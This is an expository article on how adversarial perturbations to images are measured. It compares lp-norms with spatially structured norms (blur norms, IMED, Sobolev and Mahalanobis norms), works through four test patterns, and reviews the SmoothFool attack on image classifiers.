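# Norms for spatially structured image perturbations in adversarial robustness

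## How adversarial examples are defined, and what lp-norms leave out

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning classifier that someone has altered slightly, changing the classifier's answer but not the correct label. The best-known cases are photographs. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one in which a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "panda", then labels the same photograph "gibbon" after an attacker adds faint noise.

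Researchers who attack or defend classifiers need a rule for which changes to an image count as small. Most use an lp-norm, which combines the changes to individual pixels into a single number. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) report in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that most work uses the l2 or l∞ norm. Both are simple to compute and convenient in proofs, but they ignore where in the image the changes are and whether the changes form smooth shading or fine noise.

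Other measures take account of how a perturbation is arranged in space. Some average the perturbation over small neighbourhoods before measuring it, some measure it region by region or at several scales, and some calculate how much brightness moves from one part of the image to another, and how far. None is standard, and several come from image matching, statistics and the study of fluid mixing.

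### Images, perturbations and norms

A grey image of 32 × 32 pixels is an array of 1,024 brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Placing the values in one long row gives a vector x with d entries, where d is 1,024 for the grey image and 3,072 for a colour image of the same size. A classifier f takes x and returns a label. If x′ is an altered version of x, the perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x, which also has d entries. A positive entry brightens its pixel and a negative entry darkens it.

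A norm N assigns every perturbation δ a nonnegative size N(δ) and follows three rules. Only the zero perturbation has size zero. Multiplying a perturbation by a number multiplies its size by the absolute value of that number. The size of a sum of perturbations is at most the sum of their sizes, which is the triangle inequality. A seminorm follows the second and third rules but may also assign size zero to some nonzero perturbations. An attacker limited only by a seminorm can amplify those perturbations as far as the brightness scale allows.

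For p ≥ 1 the lp-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2, it is Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates, and the l∞-norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists "l0", the number of pixels that differ, alongside l2 and l∞. However, l0 is not a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves that count unchanged, which breaks the second rule.

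The perturbation set contains every perturbation the attacker may use. *Elytra* (2025) restates the formulation of Madry and colleagues, in which the defender picks this set to capture perceptual similarity between images and then trains the classifier against the worst perturbation in it. The set is usually a norm ball, meaning every δ with N(δ) ≤ ε for some radius ε. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the l∞-norm with ε = 8/255, which it describes as the most common choice for CIFAR, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs. Each of the 3,072 numbers in an image may then change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

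Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across the image. Any perturbation is a sum of wave patterns, each with a whole number of cycles across the width and the height. The Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. Smooth shading consists mostly of low-frequency waves, and fine noise mostly of high-frequency ones. In an image 32 pixels wide, the highest-frequency wave alternates between bright and dark at every pixel, completing 16 cycles across the width.

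Adversarial perturbations occur at both ends of this range. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, compared published perturbations against two classifiers. The perturbations against GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, were mainly high-frequency and had no meaningful interpretation. Those against a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s were mainly low-frequency and resembled the average 3 minus the average 7.

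### The general definition

Let x be an image with true label y that the classifier gets right. Fix a norm N and a radius ε. An adversarial example for x is an image x′ with

N(x′ − x) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines adversarial examples for an arbitrary norm and treats both the norm and the radius as part of the modelling assumption. It describes the norm ball as a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) allows any distance between images, not just one given by a norm, and adds that popular attacks use l2 and l∞ for practical reasons.

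The definition contains a gap. It compares the classifier's answer on x′ with the label of x, and a mismatch is only a mistake if x′ still belongs to the class of x. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, close the gap with an explicit condition. They require that every image in the region

R(x) = {z : N(z − x) ≤ ε}

has the same true class as x, in the sense that a human observer would classify all of them alike. They then define the robustness of f at x as the size, under N, of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The classifier is not robust at x if that size is at most ε. The region depends on the images and their classes and has nothing to do with any particular classifier. A choice of norm and radius is therefore a factual claim about images, and the claim can be false.

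Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compare three rival definitions of a successful attack. Let c(x) be the true class of x. An attack may count as successful when (1) the classifier's answer changes, f(x′) ≠ f(x); (2) the answer is wrong for the new image, f(x′) ≠ c(x′); or (3) the answer is wrong for the original image, f(x′) ≠ c(x). The three conditions coincide if the classifier was right about x and the perturbation doesn't change the true class, and they nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. They can differ when the perturbation changes the true class. If the allowed region is so large that it contains a 3 repainted as a 7, a classifier that answers "7" is right, but the first and third definitions still count the attack as successful.

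### Two meanings of "small"

Authors call a perturbation "small" either because people do not notice it or because it does not change what the image shows. If the people who decide the labels cannot notice a change, the class is presumably safe. But a visible change can also leave the class intact, as when a sticker on a road sign is easy to see but does not change the sign's meaning. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) conflates the two senses when it requires perturbations to be imperceptible on the grounds that the content then stays the same. The inference is sound, but the requirement excludes every visible change that is equally harmless to the content.

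Researchers can set ε by asking people what they notice, which follows the first sense, or by measuring how far apart the classes are, which follows the second. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems (2026)* used the first method. A panel of six US election-security experts voted on which levels of noise they could not perceive, and the majority vote fixed the radii at 16/255 for l∞, 2 for l2 and 20 for l1. In practice, many researchers do neither with much care. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) complain that the choice of ε is often arbitrary and rests on looking at a few altered images. To make attacks under different norms comparable, they instead pick the radius at which accuracy falls to a third of its normal value. This calibrates the attack against the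 classifier, but doesn't measure what people notice or how far apart the classes are.

There is a good case for the class-based sense. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reports a search that found no compelling example of a real product or service that someone would want to attack but could attack only with indistinguishable changes. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, but if a subtle change fails they can try a less subtle one. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, accordingly drops distance from the definition and counts as adversarial any x′ that keeps its true class but that the classifier gets wrong, whether the change is a rotation, a blur or added noise.

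Borji's version is hard to apply because nobody can write down the set of class-preserving changes. Mangal and colleagues give this as one of several reasons for keeping lp balls. They argue that a guarantee must quantify over a precise set, and that if a second neural network measures similarity, an attacker can fool both networks at once. They defend robustness inside a small lp ball as a minimal requirement for any safe classifier. This seems right, but it only supports using some exact formula, and a norm that depends on how the changes are arranged is just as exact as an lp-norm.

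### How authors have justified the norm and the radius

Fawzi and colleagues reviewed the choices of norm and radius that existed in 2015, and their discussion still covers most of the options. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in deep networks, used the l2-norm and judged by inspection whether perturbations were "sufficiently small", without deriving a radius. Goodfellow and colleagues used the l∞-norm, arguing that digital images have limited precision, so a change below 1/255 per pixel cannot carry information about the class. In practice they set the radius much higher for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Fawzi and colleagues measured the l2 distance from each training image to the nearest training image of the opposite class, called the average of these distances κ, and assumed that perturbations of size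 κ/10 do not change the class. Of the three approaches, only this one bases the radius on the classes in the data, and its factor of ten is a guess.

They also examined an argument that the l∞-norm is better than the l2-norm. Goodfellow had observed that an l2 ball of radius 3.96 around an MNIST digit can contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7. He then considered the l∞ ball of radius 3.96/√784 ≈ 0.141, where 784 is the number of pixels, and found that it excluded the same class changes. The trouble is that every perturbation satisfies

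‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞,

so this l∞ ball lies wholly inside the l2 ball and occupies a vanishing fraction of its volume when d is large. A smaller set naturally contains fewer bad images. Fawzi and colleagues proposed comparing balls of equal volume instead. An l∞ ball of radius ε is a cube of side 2ε, and for large d the l2 ball of the same volume has radius about 0.48 · ε√d, where 0.48 is √(2/(eπ)). On that footing the fair l∞ radius for the digits is about 0.3, twice what Goodfellow had allowed. They still thought the l∞-norm probably the better choice for digits.

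For other images, the l2 norm works better. Their counterexample is a toy task of telling sports balls apart in pictures that contain only pale grey (about 0.9) and white (1). No pixel differs by more than 0.11 between any two pictures, so the l∞ ball of radius 0.11 around a basketball contains a football, and also an umbrella. The l2 ball of equal volume excludes both. Comparing balls of equal volume is only a convention, since nearly all the volume of either ball consists of noise-like perturbations. But the example is still enough to support their conclusion that the right norm depends on the application and that researchers should probably design new ones.

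On photographs, too, the l2-norm would fail even if the radii were matched more carefully. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness (2019)* shows a nearly imperceptible change of l2 size 24.3 beside a smaller one, of size 23.2, that removes the object.

### Why no lp-norm depends on arrangement

Take any perturbation δ and shuffle its entries, so that position i now holds the entry that used to be at position π(i). The shuffled perturbation has

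|δ_π(1)|ᵖ + … + |δ_π(d)|ᵖ = |δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ,

because both sides add the same terms in a different order; and the largest absolute entry, which is the l∞-norm, also stays the same.

A compact patch and the same pixels scattered across the image therefore have equal lp-norms for every p. A perturbation that brightens the left half of the image by c and darkens the right half by c also has the same lp-norms as one that alternates between +c and −c at every pixel, because shuffling the pixels turns one into the other. So no lp-norm, or combination of lp-norms, can measure locality or spatial frequency. Flipping the sign of any entry doesn't change an lp-norm either, because the formula uses only absolute values.

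Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, made the same two points about measures of image quality, well before the literature on adversarial examples. They listed the assumptions behind squared error and other lp measures, among them that neither the spatial relations between pixels nor the signs of the errors matter. To show the effect of signs, they made two altered versions of a photograph, one with a constant added to every pixel and one with the same constant given a random sign at each pixel. Both versions had a mean squared error of 400, which corresponds to 20 grey levels per pixel. The structural similarity index, an alternative measure that equals 1 for identical images, was 0.982 for the constant shift and 0.403 for the random signs.

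Changing p can affect how smooth a perturbation is, but an lp-norm ignores how the pixels are arranged, whatever the value of p. Duhme and colleagues generated attacks under lp-norms for values of p between 1 and 2 and found that the smoothness of the perturbations varied with p; values from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparse and smooth. At each step, an attack looks for the perturbation in the ball that raises the classifier's loss fastest. Under an lp-norm, the change to each pixel depends on the loss gradient at that pixel, and p determines how strongly the attack favours pixels with large gradients. All the spatial structure therefore comes from the gradient. Shuffling the pixels of the finished perturbation leaves it in the ball, although it will probably no longer fool the classifier.

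Duhme and colleagues knew of no smoothness measures for adversarial perturbations, so they built their own to describe what they found. One of them averages how much a perturbation changes when it is smoothed with increasing strength α, with weight e^(−α), so perturbations that smoothing barely alters count as smooth. This works as a description but would fail as a limit on an attacker, because smoothing does not alter a uniform brightening, and the average is therefore zero however strong the brightening is. The average is a seminorm if the smoothing operation is linear and the change is measured with a norm.

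### Four test perturbations

Simple patterns let us compare norms by hand. The four below are on a 32 × 32 grey image whose edges wrap around: the right edge adjoins the left and the bottom adjoins the top, so no pixel has a special position. The number c is a small positive brightness.

- Flat: +c at every pixel.
- Checkerboard: +c and −c alternating, like the squares of a chessboard.
- Block: +4c on one 8 × 8 square, zero elsewhere. The square coincides with one cell of the grid that divides the image into 8 × 8 squares.
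- Scattered: +4c on one pixel in each 4 × 4 cell, at the same place in every cell, zero elsewhere.

If s pixels change by ±a and the rest stay the same, every lp-norm of the perturbation equals a · s^(1/p). *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) uses this simplification to design its test images. The flat and checkerboard perturbations have a = c and s = 1,024, and the block and scattered perturbations have a = 4c and s = 64.

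| Perturbation | Pixels changed | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1,024 | 1024c | 32c | c |
| Checkerboard | 1,024 | 1024c | 32c | c |
| Block | 64 | 256c | 32c | 4c |
| Scattered | 64 | 256c | 32c | 4c |

The factor of 4 gives all four perturbations the same l2 norm. For p below 2, flat and checkerboard have larger lp-norms than block and scattered; for p above 2, they have smaller ones. With c = 8/255, an l∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains flat and checkerboard but not the other two, while an l2 ball of radius 1.01 contains all four. Flat and checkerboard have the same lp-norm for every p, as do block and scattered, so no lp-norm can distinguish the two perturbations in either pair.

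The flat and checkerboard perturbations are the two extremes of spatial frequency. The flat one lies entirely at frequency zero, and the checkerboard entirely in the fastest wave, with 16 cycles in each direction. The block and scattered perturbations differ in locality, since the same 64 changes are in one place in the block and all over the image in the scattered one. They also differ in frequency, with about 82% of the block's squared l2-norm in waves with fewer than four cycles in each direction, compared with about 6% for scattered. Locality and frequency are still separate properties, because a single changed pixel and random noise over the whole image differ in locality, but both contain every frequency in equal strength, at least on average for the noise.

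A classifier can respond very differently to the flat and checkerboard patterns, even though the two have the same size in every lp-norm at equal c. Fawzi and colleagues built a toy task in which images of one class contain a vertical line and have a small amount a added to every pixel, and images of the other class contain a horizontal line and have a subtracted. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the pixels and ignoring the line. On a 32 × 32 image, its smallest adversarial perturbation is the flat pattern with c = a, up to sign, which darkens or brightens every pixel by a and has an l2-norm of 32a. A checkerboard of any strength sums to zero, so it never changes this classifier's answer.

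### What a better measure would have to register

Attacks that restrict perturbations to certain frequencies have existed for years, but most of them filter the perturbation through a mask that someone chose by hand. *Frame the adversary* (2026) describes the alternative, deriving such attacks from a constraint on structured perturbations, as largely unexplored. A norm that depends on arrangement would supply such a constraint. Four tests help in judging a candidate N:

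1. Frequency. Do flat and checkerboard have different sizes, and which is larger?
2. Locality. Do block and scattered have different sizes, and which is larger?
3. Position. Does the block keep its size when it moves four pixels sideways, off the 8-pixel grid? Every lp-norm passes, since moving the block is a shuffle. A measure that uses fixed regions may not.
4. Free changes. Does any real perturbation have size zero, or a size so close to zero that the attacker can make it very strong within the radius?

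In the first two tests, only the ratios between sizes matter, because doubling a norm and its radius together leaves the perturbation set unchanged. Saying that the checkerboard has size 3c therefore means little without the size of the flat pattern under the same norm. The tests also do not determine whether a ratio should be high or low. A norm under which the checkerboard is small lets the attacker use strong fine noise, while one under which the flat pattern is small allows strong shading. Which is acceptable depends on what the attacker can do and which changes preserve the class.

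## Norms that blur the perturbation before measuring it

The simplest norms that depend on how a perturbation's changes are arranged in the image blur the perturbation and then take an ordinary lp-norm of the result. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If a perturbation brightens one pixel and darkens the next, the two changes largely cancel, but if it brightens or darkens a whole wide area, the blur leaves the change almost the same.

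The weights of the average form a small array k, the kernel. Applying the kernel at every pixel is convolution, written k * δ. At row i and column j,

(k * δ)(i, j) = Σ k(a, b) · δ(i − a, j − b),

where the sum runs over the positions (a, b) in the kernel. The blur norm is then

N(δ) = ‖k * δ‖ₚ.

In a colour image, each channel gets the same blur separately.

One example is the kernel [1 4 1]/6, applied along the rows and then along the columns. Each pass replaces a pixel's value with 4/6 of that value plus 1/6 of the value on either side. The flat perturbation does not change. On the checkerboard, both neighbours have the opposite sign, so one pass leaves (4 − 1 − 1)/6 = 1/3 of each value, and two passes leave 1/9. The block keeps its value of 4c in the interior and softens at the edges. Each isolated pixel of the scattered perturbation drops to (4/6)² · 4c ≈ 1.78c, and the rest spreads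 to the eight surrounding pixels.

| Perturbation | l1 after blurring | l2 after blurring | l∞ after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1024c | 32c | c |
| Checkerboard | 114c | 3.6c | 0.11c |
| Block | 256c | 29.8c | 4c |
| Scattered | 256c | 16c | 1.78c |

Before blurring, all four perturbations had an l2-norm of 32c. After blurring, the norm of the flat perturbation is nine times that of the checkerboard for every p. With p = ∞ and a radius of 8/255, an attacker may brighten the whole image by 8 grey levels or add a checkerboard that alternates between +72 and −72 levels.

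The block is also larger than the scattered perturbation under l2 and l∞, but the two remain equal under l1. The weights in this kernel are nonnegative and sum to 1, so blurring preserves the l1 norm when all the pixel changes have the same sign. An l1 blur norm therefore fails the locality test. All versions pass the position test because the same kernel applies at every pixel, so the block has the same size wherever it lies.

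### When the blurred size is a norm

Convolution is linear, so a blur norm always scales correctly and obeys the triangle inequality. Whether it meets the remaining requirement for a norm, that only the zero perturbation has size zero, depends on the kernel. If k averages over a 4 × 4 box with equal weights, the blurred checkerboard is zero everywhere, because every 4 × 4 square contains eight pixels at +c and eight at −c. The box average therefore gives only a seminorm, which does not limit the checkerboard's amplitude c.

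Convolution multiplies each wave in the perturbation by a fixed number that depends only on the wave's frequency. These numbers make up the kernel's frequency response H(u, v), where u and v count the cycles across the width and the height. For the [1 4 1]/6 kernel on a 32 × 32 image,

H(u, v) = h(u) · h(v), with h(u) = (2 + cos(2πu/32))/3.

This is 1 for the flat wave and reaches its minimum, 1/9, for the checkerboard. Blurring removes a perturbation entirely only if H is zero at every frequency the perturbation contains, so the blur norm is a true norm exactly when H is nonzero at every frequency that fits the image. The 4 × 4 box does not give a true norm, because it removes every wave with 8 or 16 cycles across the width or the height, which is 183 of the 1,024 frequencies.

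Whether the condition holds can depend on the size of the image. A 3 × 3 box average removes waves that repeat every three pixels. No such wave fits an image 32 pixels wide with wrapped edges, so the box gives a norm there, but at 33 pixels it gives a seminorm. The difference matters less than it seems, because even on the 32-pixel image the box shrinks the wave with 11 cycles in each direction by a factor of about 730. A Gaussian kernel, whose weights follow a bell curve, never has a response of zero, but with a standard deviation of one pixel it shrinks the checkerboard by a factor of about 4,800. Like the box at 32 pixels, it gives a norm that behaves like a seminorm in practice.

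An easy fix is to add a small multiple of the ordinary lp-norm. The result, ‖k * δ‖ₚ + η‖δ‖ₚ with η > 0, is a norm for any kernel k and limits every pattern. Adding together blur norms with kernels of different widths leads to the multi-level norms.

### The IMage Euclidean Distance

Researchers in image matching arrived at the same construction from another direction. The squared l2-norm is a sum of δᵢ² over the pixels, with no terms that combine different pixels. A quadratic form adds such terms:

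N(δ) = √(δᵀGδ), where δᵀGδ = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ.

If gᵢⱼ is positive for neighbouring pixels i and j, two neighbouring changes of the same sign increase the total and two of opposite sign reduce it. Wang, Zhang and Feng (2005), in *On the Euclidean distance of images*, proposed a distance of this kind, the IMage Euclidean Distance or IMED, in which gᵢⱼ depends only on how far apart the two pixels are. The usual choice is Gaussian,

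gᵢⱼ = (1/(2πσ²)) · exp(−|Pᵢ − Pⱼ|²/(2σ²)),

where Pᵢ is the position of pixel i and σ sets how far the interaction reaches. The distance between two images is the size of their difference.

IMED is the l2 distance between blurred images. The proof, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Process Model with Tensorial Inputs*, repeat for three-dimensional designs of printed antennas, takes one line. A positive definite matrix G factors as AᵀA, so

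δᵀGδ = δᵀAᵀAδ = (Aδ)ᵀ(Aδ) = ‖Aδ‖₂².

Several matrices A satisfy this. Sun and colleagues (2015) describe the symmetric one, A = G^(1/2), known as the standardizing transform. On an image with wrapped edges, this A is a convolution. If G is Gaussian with width σ, A is very nearly a Gaussian blur of width σ/√2.

Conversely, the l2 column of the table is a case of IMED. If the matrix K performs the blur with kernel k, the l2 blur norm is the quadratic form with G = KᵀK. For [1 4 1]/6, combining the kernel with itself along one axis gives the weights [1 8 18 8 1]/36. In two dimensions the entries of G are 324, 144, 64, 18, 8 and 1, all divided by 1,296, for pixels at distances 0, 1, √2, 2, √5 and √8, and zero beyond that. They depend only on distance and fall as it grows, as IMED requires. With Gaussian weights and σ = 1, IMED gives 32c, 0.46c, 29.1c and 12.8c for the flat, checkerboard, block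 and scattered perturbations.

To produce a norm, G must be positive definite, which weights that fall with distance don't guarantee. *Feature Learning by Multidimensional Scaling and its Applications in Object Recognition* (Wang and Boyer, 2013) describes the weight only as a continuous decreasing function of distance, while Chen and colleagues add the requirement that G be positive definite. Suppose the weight is 1 at distance zero, 0.3 for pixels that share an edge and zero for all others. Each pixel of the checkerboard has four neighbours of opposite sign, so δᵀGδ = 1024c² · (1 − 4 · 0.3) ≈ −205c². These weights don't define a distance, because a squared size can't be negative.

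IMED was meant for recognition, where it should ignore differences that do not matter. Li and Lu (2009) describe it as robust to noise and small deformation. Its robustness to small deformation shows in an image of a vertical line of brightness a, one pixel wide and 32 pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the line one pixel sideways changes the image more than erasing it does in the l2-norm (8a versus 5.7a), but less under IMED with σ = 1 (3.2a versus 3.6a).

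Ignoring noise is less desirable in a distance used for adversarial attacks, because a small ball then contains very noisy images, and a classifier that is robust in this ball must give all of them the same label as the original. Image matching only requires the distance to rank ordinary images sensibly, so good matching results for IMED are weak evidence that its balls contain only images of the same class.

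### Blurring as a weight on each frequency

For p = 2, the effect of any blur can be written directly in terms of waves. Let δ̂(u, v) be the Fourier coefficient of the wave with frequency (u, v). It is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose phase determines where the crests lie. Scale the Fourier transform so that the squared magnitudes add up to the squared l2-norm. By the convolution theorem, the coefficient of the blurred perturbation is H(u, v) · δ̂(u, v), so

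‖k * δ‖₂² = Σ |H(u, v)|² · |δ̂(u, v)|².

An l2 blur norm is thus an l2-norm with a weight on each frequency. The scattered perturbation can be used to check this. It repeats every four pixels in both directions, so it contains only waves with 0, 8 or 16 cycles along each axis. Waves with 8 cycles count twice, once for each direction, which gives four frequencies per axis and sixteen coefficients, each of magnitude 8c. The squared weights along one axis are 1, 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, which add up to 2, so their products over both axes add up to 4. The squared norm is 64c² · 4 = 256c², and the norm is 16c, as in the table.

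Conversely, for any nonnegative frequency weights that are equal at (u, v) and (−u, −v), the inverse Fourier transform yields a kernel whose l2 blur norm has those weights. That kernel may have negative entries and may sharpen instead of blurring. Choosing an l2 norm from this family therefore means choosing its weights.

### Sobolev norms

Sobolev norms are a standard family of frequency weights from analysis. Thiffeault (2011), in *Using multiscale norms to quantify mixing and transport*, uses them to measure how well a fluid has been stirred. On a 32 × 32 image, with u and v running from −15 to 16, his definition for order q becomes

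‖δ‖_(q) = ( Σ (1 + 4π²(u² + v²))^q · |δ̂(u, v)|² )^(1/2).

The Sobolev norm of order zero is the l2-norm. A positive order makes fine detail count more, and the norm of order one measures the perturbation together with its gradient. A negative order makes coarse changes count more, much as blurring does. The order can also be fractional.

| Perturbation | Order −1 | Order 0 | Order +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
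| Flat | 32c | 32c | 32c |
| Checkerboard | 0.23c | 32c | 4,550c |
| Block | 8.6c | 32c | 851c |
| Scattered | 8.0c | 32c | 2,786c |

The order −1 norm of the flat perturbation is 142 times that of the checkerboard, but the norms of the block and the scattered pixels are nearly equal. These last two both raise the image's average brightness by c/4, which alone contributes 8c to the norm. Other frequencies add little because the weights fall quickly, and even a wave with a single cycle across the image shrinks by a factor of more than six. Removing the average first gives norms of 3.0c for the block and 0.43c for the scattered pixels. The factor 4π² in the weights comes from the width of the domain and is natural in a fluid problem. For images it is another parameter to choose, and a smaller factor makes the weights fall more gently.

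A simpler version drops the 1 and uses the weight (4π²(u² + v²))^q. Thiffeault prefers it but restricts it to functions whose average is zero, which he can do because he subtracts the mean concentration beforehand. An attacker's perturbation may have any average. A flat perturbation has size zero if the order is positive and infinite weight if the order is negative. Keeping the 1 avoids both problems.

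Stirring gives a good picture of what a negative order measures. Picture a drop of dye in a liquid where diffusion is negligible. Stirring draws the dye out into ever thinner threads, but every particle keeps its concentration, so the variance never changes. In the same way, shuffling pixels leaves every lp-norm unchanged. Norms of negative order fall as the threads become finer. Thiffeault also proves an inequality which, with the scaling used here, reads

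‖δ‖₂² ≤ ‖δ‖_(1) · ‖δ‖_(−1).

The squared l2-norm is at most the product of the norms of order −1 and +1, so if the l2-norm stays fixed and the norm of order −1 goes to zero, the norm of order +1 must grow without bound. The checkerboard is a single wave, so the two sides are equal: 4,550c · 0.225c = 1,024c².

The norms of order q and −q are also dual to each other, meaning that the largest inner product of a vector w with a perturbation of order-q norm at most 1 is the order −q norm of w. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the Fourier coefficients, and it works for any positive frequency weights if the dual norm uses their inverses. So if a linear classifier scores images by wᵀx, a perturbation with ‖δ‖_(q) ≤ ε can change the score by at most ε‖w‖_(−q). When the norm on perturbations gives high frequencies large weights, the dual norm gives them small weights, so the classifier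 can use fine detail without raising this bound much.

Elsewhere in the theory of robustness, Sobolev norms usually measure the classifier rather than the perturbation. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (2021) uses the square root of the classifier's average squared gradient over its inputs. It uses an average because the worst-case gradient can be enormous on a negligible set of inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that the function to be learned lies in a Sobolev ball. In these works, frequency refers to how fast an output varies as the whole image changes, which has no direct connection with how brightness varies across the pixels.

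### Mahalanobis norms and other matrices

The matrix in a quadratic form can also come from data. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of a collection of inputs, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis norm is

N(δ) = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The Mahalanobis norm is small for changes in directions in which the data vary a lot and large for changes that the data rarely show. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) uses it as one case of a general perturbation set, ‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where Ω is any matrix the defender chooses. If δ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, its log-density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis norm, so a Mahalanobis ball contains exactly the most probable perturbations.

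The method was designed for data other than images and tested on malware detection, credit risk and spam. The Windows malware data have 2,381 features per file, some of which cannot change without breaking the program. Networks were trained against perturbations from different sets, matched in average l2 size, and then attacked with methods from other papers. Every non-uniform set gave a better defence than the plain l2 ball in all three applications. This is good evidence for fitting the set to the data when features have different meanings and scales, but pixels all share one scale, so the result may not carry over to images.

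On images, a Mahalanobis norm would behave very differently from IMED, even though both account for how neighbouring pixels are related. If image statistics are the same at every position, Σ acts as a convolution, and the Mahalanobis norm gives each frequency a squared weight of 1 divided by its variance in the data. In photographs this variance falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so the weight grows roughly in proportion to the frequency, as in the simpler Sobolev norm of order one. Fine noise therefore has a large Mahalanobis norm. It is small under IMED, which uses G itself rather than an inverse. If the pixel covariance were exactly the Gaussian G with σ = 1, the checkerboard would measure 0.46c under IMED and about 2,200c under the Mahalanobis norm.

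Erdemir and colleagues also use diagonal matrices Ω, which give each feature its own weight. On an image, the weighted norm depends on where a change lies, so it fails the position test. It also cannot distinguish a flat change from a checkerboard one, because it uses only the absolute value of the change at each pixel.

Theoretical work has also used norms of this kind. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) analyse linear classifiers on Gaussian data when a positive symmetric matrix defines the attacker's norm. They find that penalising the weights with the dual of that norm can improve accuracy and robustness considerably.

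### Smooth perturbations and SmoothFool

Blur norms seem rare in research on adversarial examples, and perhaps nobody in that field has proposed one as the definition of a small perturbation. According to Duhme and colleagues, researchers usually add a term to the attack's objective that favours smooth or sparse perturbations and leave p at 1, 2 or ∞ without further investigation.

*Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020) limits perturbations by a structured norm, the nuclear norm, which treats the pixels as a matrix and adds up its singular values. The nuclear norm depends on how the pixels are arranged, but it measures neither frequency nor locality. Each of the four test perturbations is the product of a row pattern and a column pattern, so each has one nonzero singular value and a nuclear norm of 32c. Reordering rows or columns doesn't change the nuclear norm, yet it can turn the block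 into the scattered pixels.

The closest work to a blur norm is an attack. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, define the roughness of a perturbation as the squared l2-norm of the part that a low-pass filter h removes:

Ω(δ; h) = ‖δ − h * δ‖₂².

The square root of roughness is a seminorm with frequency weight |1 − H(u, v)|. If h is the [1 4 1]/6 kernel, this root is 0 for flat, 28.4c for checkerboard, 5.5c for block and 19.2c for scattered. Uniform brightening has zero roughness however large it is, so limiting the attacker requires a second term. SmoothFool looks for a perturbation with small ‖δ‖₂ + λΩ(δ; h) that changes the classifier's answer and keeps every pixel in the valid range, where λ sets how much smoothness matters.

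The attack approximates a solution in repeated steps:

1. Run DeepFool, an earlier attack that looks for the smallest l2 perturbation, to find a nearby point x_p on the classifier's decision boundary.
2. Compute the direction w perpendicular to the boundary at that point, from the gradients of the two competing class scores.
3. Blur that direction with a low-pass filter g and move along g * w until reaching the boundary, treated as flat. The step is g * w multiplied by wᵀ(x_p − x) / wᵀ(g * w).
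4. Where pixels leave the valid range, subtract a blurred correction, because cutting each pixel off separately would bring sharp edges back.
5. Repeat from the new image until the classifier's answer changes.

The third step is related to the norms above. Let G be the matrix that blurs with g, and suppose its frequency response is positive. Among all perturbations that reach a flat boundary, the one with the smallest √(δᵀG⁻¹δ) points along g * w. Each step of SmoothFool therefore solves a linear problem under a Mahalanobis norm with covariance G, though Dabouei and colleagues present g only as a convenient way to smooth the direction.

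The SmoothFool paper tests its attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 10,000 ImageNet images, using networks that were standard in 2019. With a Gaussian g of standard deviation 2, the attack changed the answer on more than 99.9% of correctly classified images. On VGG16, an ImageNet network, the high-frequency part held about 87% of the squared l2-norm of DeepFool's perturbations and 5% of SmoothFool's. The paper reports that SmoothFool's perturbations were 1.8 times larger than DeepFool's, but its table shows bigger differences. The average l2 sizes were 0.58 for SmoothFool and 0.25 for DeepFool on VGG16, and 1.60 and 0.19 on one of the CIFAR-10 networks, a ratio of more than eight.

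On CIFAR-10, the attack still fooled the networks on at least half the images when the blur had a standard deviation of 32.8 pixels, about the width of the image. A blur this wide leaves little more than a constant shift in each colour channel. Susceptibility also varied by class, with one network misclassifying 52% of birds but 6.5% of automobiles at a standard deviation of 100 pixels.

Smooth perturbations were also more effective against defences designed for fine noise. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on strong l∞-style noise attacks, DeepFool succeeded on 12.3% of images, while SmoothFool succeeded on 57.2%, 67.3% and 72.8% at standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. Training on SmoothFool perturbations at standard deviation 1 cut the attack's success at that setting to 11.5%, but smoother perturbations still fooled the network on up to 53.4% of images.

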